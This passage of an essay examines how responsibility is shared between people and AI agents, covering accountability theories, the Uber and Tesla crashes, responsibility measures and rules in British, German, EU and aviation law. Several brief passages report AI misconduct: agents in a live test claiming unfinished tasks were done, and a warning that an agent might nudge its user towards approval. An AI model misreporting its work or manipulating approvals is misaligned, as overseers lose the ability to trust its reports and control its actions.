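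Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some systems the gap is unavoidable. They require that:

- an agent bears responsibility only if it helped to cause the outcome
- its share is no larger than its ability to foresee the outcome
- at least one agent bears a significant share
- the shares add up to 100%.

In their model, these requirements conflict when people and AI agents form a loop, each adapting to the other, and the AI agents are autonomous enough. An agent's autonomy here is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for acting outside what its supervisor would approve and one for forming beliefs independently of hers. If the lowest product in a loop of *n* participants is Λ, each participant can bear a share of at most 1 − Λ. The shares can therefore add up to 100% only if

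*n*(1 − Λ) ≥ 1.

If the calendar assistant scores 0.8 for acting and 0.7 for beliefs, Λ is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The assistant and its user form a loop of two, so their shares of the responsibility can add up to at most 2 × (1 − 0.56) = 88%, and at least 12% belongs to nobody. If the assistant never learned from the user's reactions, there would be no loop and no conflict, however autonomous it was.

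The result is less alarming than it sounds, because software receives shares as well as people, and even a full allocation may leave part of the responsibility with a program that cannot be held accountable. Larger loops can also tolerate more autonomy (up to 0.9 with ten participants, compared with 0.5 with two), whereas the problem of many hands would suggest the opposite. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that no amount of transparency can remove the conflict at a given level of autonomy. This is partly true by definition, because in their model an agent counts as less autonomous once the supervisor shares its information. Their 3,000 simulations test only the model's internal consistency.

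The least defensible requirement for dividing responsibility is that the shares add up to 100%. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reject the idea that more responsibility for one person leaves less for the others. A user and a developer can each be fully answerable for the same harm. In medicine, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, also propose sharing responsibility as a solution to responsibility gaps.

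### Answering without being to blame

Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would have objected to this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

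On their account, she owes the students an answer even if she did nothing wrong. She may be able to justify the pattern, or excuse it because she couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and an unforeseeable harm leaves no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she set the agent's rules and could take precautions against this type of harm, even if she couldn't have foreseen this particular instance.

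Responsibility also depends on what failed. If the person in charge wrote careless rules or never reviewed the results, she is responsible. If she wrote good rules and the software didn't follow them, the provider is responsible. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge, so it doesn't cover agents that negotiate with other people's agents.

This seems the most useful of the recent proposals because the injured party gets an explanation without anyone having to invent a culprit. It fills the gap in accountability but leaves the gap in culpability open, which is reasonable when nobody was careless. In practice, the public may not distinguish accountability from culpability, so a person who always has to answer for a system could easily be blamed for what it does.

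### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator closest to a failure in a complex automated system can take the blame for it, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who wrongly believed that a valve had closed. The light on their panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close.

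On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, and discarded its record of her previous movements with each change, so it failed to predict her path.

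The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the test system was driving. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

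The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

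Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator was partly responsible, because watching the road was her job and doing it would probably have made a difference. But decades of research on vigilance had shown that people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, and Uber had chosen to rely on one person to do it alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who wrote before the case ended, argued that some moral blame also belonged to Uber, for testing unsafe features on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, for inviting such tests to attract technology companies. The investigators found failures by several parties, but only the person closest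 to the crash received a criminal sentence, which is the pattern Elish describes.

### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Ordinary people's judgments may reinforce this pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver steered and the secondary driver could override the primary, and either could be a person or a machine.

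Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame in stories about a car with a primary and a secondary driver. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver intervened, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others, the primary driver headed for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that national safety rules might be needed.

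Beckers and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible result in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to prevent the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. Explaining the driver's difficulty therefore doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a moral crumple zone.

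Other experiments found that people judged machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in comparable situations, whichever of them would have found the situation harder. This is compatible with the earlier result because these participants judged cars that had only one driver. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) is harder to reconcile with it. Liu and Du found that when a human and automation shared control of a car, people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human had. The bias against human drivers may therefore be limited to cases where both are at fault. All these experiments used hypothetical stories, and jurors who hear days of evidence may judge differently.

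### Measuring the person's contribution

A measure of how much the person affected the outcome could correct such judgments. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one based on information theory. It asks how uncertain the outcome remains once the system's output is known. If the output settles the outcome, the person contributed nothing of her own, and if it leaves the outcome as uncertain as before, everything depended on her. For a system that makes a recommendation *Y*, followed by an outcome *Z*, her causal responsibility is

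*R* = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known.

Take a system that recommends either accepting or declining an invitation, with each recommendation equally likely, and a user who follows both kinds 95% of the time. The two outcomes are also equally likely, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

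−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and her causal responsibility is therefore about 0.29. It changes as follows if she follows the system more or less often:

| How often she follows the recommendation | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The last row is 0 because a person who always does the opposite of what the system recommends is as predictable as one who always obeys. The score is also not the share of decisions a person makes independently of the system. A user who copied the recommendation nine times out of ten and tossed a coin the tenth time would follow it 95% of the time and score 0.29, although she decided only a tenth of the cases independently.

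Arbitrary disagreement therefore raises the score. If the recommendations are right 95% of the time, a user who catches every mistake and changes nothing else makes the right decision every time. Another user who overrides 5% of the recommendations at random is right only about 90.5% of the time. Both score 0.29. A third user who carefully checked every recommendation and found them all correct would score 0, the same as someone who accepted them all without checking.

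The result also depends on the choice of *Y*. A coding agent that asks for permission always recommends approval. Because this recommendation never varies, it explains none of the variation in the outcome, and a user who approves 97 requests in 100 scores 1. The full version of the measure avoids some of this problem by including all the information the system gathered and analysed, but that information is much harder to collect.

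Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model in which a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator with independent information makes the final choice. They assumed the operator was perfectly rational and knew how good the system was. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, her causal responsibility fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as good, her responsibility was close to 0, even though she could overrule every recommendation. When the system was set to weigh the possible mistakes very differently from how she did, she relied on it less, and her responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

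The model ignores time, so it gave the same score to a system that waits for approval and one that acts unless the operator objects. That is a serious omission for a system that runs overnight. Still, the results support Douer and Meyer's main claim that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee her much influence. In experiments they report in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people also felt more responsible when the predicted score was higher. Their actual contributions accounted for about half of this effect.

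The score is best suited to comparing designs before anyone uses them. It averages over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for one cancelled meeting. A low score also doesn't excuse someone whose duty was to catch rare mistakes, such as the operator in Tempe, who had hardly any influence on most of her journeys.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is an attempt to define the role a person must have to be fairly held responsible for an outcome. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the term from political debate about autonomous weapons to its later use in research on driving and surgery. The most influential definition, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions.

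The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if their reasons were different, its behaviour would be too. Some of these reasons are immediate, such as the need to brake for a pedestrian, and others are more distant, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to the first kind and still ignore the second. The research leader's agent had the same fault, because it responded to each clash in her diary but not to her commitment to her students.

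The second condition, tracing, requires that for each relevant action we can identify at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system who understands what it can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold her responsible for what it does, and be able to fulfil that role. In the Tempe case, the company's engineers and managers had the technical knowledge. The operator was in a position to act but may not have had the preparation to stay alert, and naming her as the person in control was not enough to satisfy the condition.

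These conditions don't require anyone to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with clear signs could be under meaningful human control without constant supervision. A user who approves every request without understanding it doesn't meet the tracing condition. The conditions are currently relatively easy to meet in robotic surgery because the robot usually copies the surgeon's movements directly.

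Critics say the idea is too vague to apply. Calvert cites them and describes attempts to make it measurable, including a method that scores how far each person connected with an automated car can exert meaningful control. An organisation can also satisfy tracing on paper just by naming a responsible person. A better test would be to show that person realistic cases and ask them to predict what the system would do. If the calendar user can't predict that the assistant will move a meeting with a client who has already flown in, she doesn't understand it well enough to be the only person responsible.

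### What the record has to show

None of this can be settled months later without good records. Baum and colleagues hold that people must be able to compare what an agent did with the instructions it had at the time, and to see patterns across many actions. For a decision that several parties have revised, the record would need to cover at least the following:

| Event | What to record | What it helps to establish |
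|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The exact action, the alternatives the system considered, the information it used and its model version | Who shaped the choice |
| Approval | Who approved, what she saw, how long she had, and what would have happened without an answer | Whether she had a real chance to refuse |
| Action | What the system did, including any difference from what she approved | Whether it stayed within her consent |
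| Change | Who altered a rule, permission or model, why, and when it took effect | Which earlier approvals still applied |
| Review | Which actions somebody checked, and what they changed afterwards | Whether anyone could have noticed a pattern |

For the lost client, these entries would show that the April proposal never mentioned clients who had booked travel, that the May update changed the meaning of a rule the user had already approved, and that nobody asked her to approve it again. The developer would then bear more responsibility than the June cancellation alone suggests.

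The record of actions should come from the calendar or mail server rather than from the agent's own report. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished. The record of who approved each action must also be reliable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that current agents lack verifiable identities and cannot reliably check who is instructing them, so a message saying "go ahead" may not have come from the user. An agent's stated reasons are worth keeping but are weak evidence of why it acted.

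More data doesn't always make responsibility easier to trace. As Baum and colleagues point out, a million machine-readable justifications are useless if nobody can read them. People affected by an action also need access to some of the record, or they can't challenge the answer they receive. But the client should see only the reasons that concern him, not the hospital appointments behind them, because he has no right to read about the user's father.

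An incomplete record can create a moral crumple zone. If the log contains the user's click but not the six other requests on her screen, the wording she saw or the developer's update, she will look like the only person who decided anything. The record should therefore include the choices of developers and employers alongside her approvals, such as how many requests one person handles and which safeguards are switched off.

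## What the law requires

For a few kinds of autonomous system, legislation already specifies who may decide on a revised plan, who must be able to step in, and who pays if somebody is hurt. These are often different people. In Germany, for example, a remote supervisor can let a driverless van cross a solid line, but the van must not carry out a dangerous instruction from the supervisor. If somebody is injured, the van's keeper (usually the owner) pays even if nobody was at fault.

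### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers vehicles that can travel by themselves safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Each authorisation must specify where the self-driving feature may operate, how people switch it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person who sits in the vehicle and could take control but isn't controlling it.

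While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the company behind the system, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau. The user still counts as the driver for other purposes, so she can't be drunk or unlicensed. Her immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, choosing to leave the car badly parked, or use outside the authorised conditions if she caused it by tampering with the equipment.

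The immunity can end before she touches the wheel. If the car needs her to drive, it issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to take control. Suppose that period is ten seconds:

| Seconds after the demand | Event | Is she immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The car, still driving itself, runs a red light | Yes |
| 12 | She hasn't responded, and the car runs a red light | No, unless the car breached certain requirements of its authorisation |
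| 7 | She took the wheel a second ago and hits a car that the software had followed too closely | Yes, unless careless driving of her own contributed |

The last row sensibly distinguishes taking control from restoring safety. The second row is harsher, and its fairness depends on the length of the period, since some drivers need more than 20 seconds to take over.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so she depends on the car's data. The Act also protects her if the authorities suspend an authorisation and she couldn't reasonably be expected to know, which would be a good rule for any permission that somebody else can change at short notice.

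The immunity applies only to criminal law. Victims can claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, as the law firm Shoosmiths describes, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The Act also lets a policy exclude the policyholder's own injuries if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

None of the immunity provisions took effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The government announced in June 2025 that it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and on that timetable no driver can rely on the immunity before then.

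### Approving a manoeuvre from a distance

German law distinguishes cars that need a driver in reserve from vehicles that need no driver. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes both sets of rules. Since 2017, a driver has been allowed to look away from the road while a conditionally automated car (Level 3 on the industry's scale) drives itself. She must take over immediately if the car prompts her to, or if she should have noticed that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The second duty is hard to reconcile with the right to look away. Britain avoids this problem by ending the driver's legal immunity only after a demand to take over.

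Germany's 2021 law allows driverless vehicles (Level 4) in approved areas. A natural person called the technical supervisor can approve manoeuvres and switch off the driving function. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the supervisor is not a substitute driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the van's lane, and the only way past it crosses a solid line:

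1. The van can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in the safest place it can find and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor releases a manoeuvre if the data let her judge it.
4. The van carries it out.

This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the system acts only after a person agrees. Her silence doesn't count as consent, so the van stays where it is if she doesn't answer. It must also stop if it loses its radio connection.

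The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre herself, but the van must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. Mercier and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for robots in 2008. Either the supervisor or the van can prevent a manoeuvre, which leaves the van stationary. This is usually safer, but a stationary van can also do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

The law gives passengers more protection than the original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Passengers can now switch off the driving function, which only the supervisor could do under the bill. The Bundestag's amendments, sent to the upper house (Bundesrat, 2021), also changed the definition of a safe stop, which now covers the safety of passengers as well as other people. If a collision is unavoidable, the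 software must put human life above property and may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, and neither the van nor its supervisor can choose otherwise.

The vehicle's keeper must pay for injuries and damage even if no one was careless, and a software fault is normally no excuse. Compulsory insurance covers this liability, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. For harm caused by automated driving, liability is capped at twice the usual limit, which makes the cap €10 million for personal injury.

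In Germany, a driver is presumed to be at fault after an accident and has to show that she took proper care. If a supervisor replaces the driver, this presumption no longer applies, and a victim who sues must prove that the supervisor negligently breached her duties. This matters little to most victims, because the vehicle keeper's insurer pays anyway. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Bundestag's researchers say it often fails because software faults are hard to prove and it has limited access to the vehicle's data.

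Few people have used these rules in regular service. On 27 April 2026, the federal motor authority reported that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit, although many cities were running trials. It had approved two Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen aimed to launch driverless taxis in Germany during 2026.

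A 2022 EU regulation allows vehicles that can drive either fully automatically or under manual control to switch between the two only when stationary. Drivers therefore never have to work out what is happening on the road within seconds of taking over, but they also cannot take over while the vehicle is moving.

### A driver and a manufacturer share the blame

Neither country's protection for drivers would have covered George McGee. On 25 April 2019, he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so he was supposed to watch the road, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

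In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had argued that Autopilot was never meant to replace a driver's attention, but Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, notes that Tesla had made bold claims about it. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

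Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times net compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If "net compensation" means Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million and the total award would fall from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending, objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

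The verdict is a counterexample to the moral crumple zone, since the jury put most of the blame on the driver but also some on Tesla, which designed the system. The verdict may be overturned on appeal, and other juries don't have to divide fault the same way. The case also shows why control of the records matters. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist.

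### Cooperation and collaboration in aircraft

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has tried to define shared authority more precisely than road law does. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions, and at Level 1 it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

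EASA's March 2024 guidance for Level 2, which it presented as "human-AI teaming", splits the level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the person reach her own goal. She has full authority and directs the work, with tasks divided in advance, and the system reports what it decides and does. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. She has only partial authority here, and the system can decide more by itself while she supervises.

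Suppose a pilot has to divert because of a technical fault. A cooperative system would plan the route to the airport she names, load it and confirm that the route is loaded. A collaborative system might warn her that fog is forming there, suggest another airport, and offer to fly while she talks to the controller. Its understanding of the situation has to match hers, and it has to communicate well enough for her to question its suggestion. Cooperation requires neither to the same degree. Developers therefore have to demonstrate more for a system that redistributes work during a flight than for one that automates a lot in a fixed pattern.

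These levels are guidance and are not yet binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in September 2026 it still described them as proposed. On 3 June 2026, it published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA accepted comments on Issue 03 until 12 August, and a consolidation phase comes next (EASA, 2026).

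EASA's conference paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible under advanced automation. It also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An airline would struggle to justify using this exemption if the person responsible for verification only glanced at the output.

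The levels don't determine compensation either. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline pay up to a limit for a passenger's injury in an accident, regardless of fault. Above the limit, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it wasn't negligent or that only a third party was to blame.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but its main oversight duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 puts duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

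- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

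The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of these requirements, because people who know about a bias can still have it. The requirement to give people support may be more useful. The Act doesn't limit how many requests one person may handle, but an employer would struggle to argue that someone making 60 decisions an hour had the support she needed. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

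Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Six months may be too short for a system that runs for years. If a manager approved a rule in March and the rule first caused harm in December, the log of her approval could already have been deleted.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. EASA's November 2025 proposal is one response to that obligation.

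A company that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). An injured person can't claim compensation under the Act and has to rely on national law or the EU's rules for defective products.

### Faulty software and later updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software. The new directive lists software as a product, which the Research Services of the German Bundestag regard as settling the question. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

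The rules on updates matter most for systems in continuous operation. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from an update that the manufacturer controls, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court can also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If an update changes a product substantially, the directive's preamble treats the changed product as newly placed on the market. A system sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027, though courts will have to decide how big the change must be.

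The law also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect is likely.

Under the directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the Miami case, Tesla's share of the compensation was 33% of $129 million, but under this rule a manufacturer whose defect contributed to the same harm would owe the victims the full compensation. It could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The rule protects victims from a driver who cannot pay by moving that risk to the manufacturer. The court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also careless.

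The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. It therefore suits cars and medical devices much better than office software.

### Official guidance for agents

In January 2026, Singapore published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, one of the first official frameworks for AI agents. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before a payment or an irreversible deletion, and regular checks on whether the oversight still works. These checks go further than Article 14,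 which requires that oversight be possible but does not specify how to tell whether it has stopped working.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The rule parallels Medsker and Virmani's objection to the word "autonomous".

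Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators could prescribe parts of an agent's interface, as they already do when they require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. These could include controls for interrupting the agent, taking over its task and editing its memory, and approval rules that override the agent's own settings. They would start with features that developers have little commercial reason to build, such as an indicator of whether the agent's isolated environment is still secure. An inspector can easily check that a button exists and works, but checking that the person using it is paying attention is much harder. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent might nudge its user towards approval.

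### One hurried approval at three in the morning

One case shows most clearly how these rules differ. At 3 a.m., a system detects that its plan won't work, generates another, and sends it to the person on duty for approval. She has several other requests open and approves it after four seconds. The new plan causes harm. The table gives the likely legal result in six settings and treats the British rules as if they were in force.

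| Setting | Who pays | Could the approver be liable? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless van in Germany | The keeper's insurer | Yes, if the victim proves negligence | How much the insurer can recover from the manufacturer |
| Driverless van in Britain | The insurer | Possibly, because the immunity covers only people inside the vehicle | Whether approving a manoeuvre counts as controlling the van |
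| Driver-assistance system in Florida | Each party at fault, according to its share | Yes, as the driver | How the appeal will affect manufacturers' share |
| Passenger aircraft | The airline | Seldom in person | Whether a regulator would consider her role realistic |
| Recruitment agent in the EU | The employer, if it broke discrimination or data protection law | Seldom in person | Whether four seconds counts as human oversight |
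| Calendar assistant | Often nobody | She bears the loss herself | What the provider owes her under its contract |

In the German case, four seconds would be strong evidence that the supervisor hadn't judged the manoeuvre properly. The keeper must store the time of each release, the software version and any commands sent to the van. The list in the 2021 bill doesn't include what the supervisor saw or how many other vans she was handling, which would show whether her employer had given her an impossible job. If the van's proposal was dangerous, the manufacturer may be liable too, and her haste would not reduce what it owes the victim under the new directive.

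The recruitment case depends on whether a person really made the decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. Under regulators' guidance, a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from this rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A rejected applicant could argue by analogy that the agent had made the decision and the recruiter had only clicked. No statute sets a minimum time for a review, so a court would have to consider what the recruiter could have understood in four seconds.

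The law helps the calendar user least. If she is half asleep when she approves a new time for the client meeting, and the client leaves, her loss is purely financial, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover it. The assistant isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. Her contract with the provider may limit what she can claim, and the provider will point out that she approved the change.

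She would also find it hard to tell the client that the message wasn't hers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.
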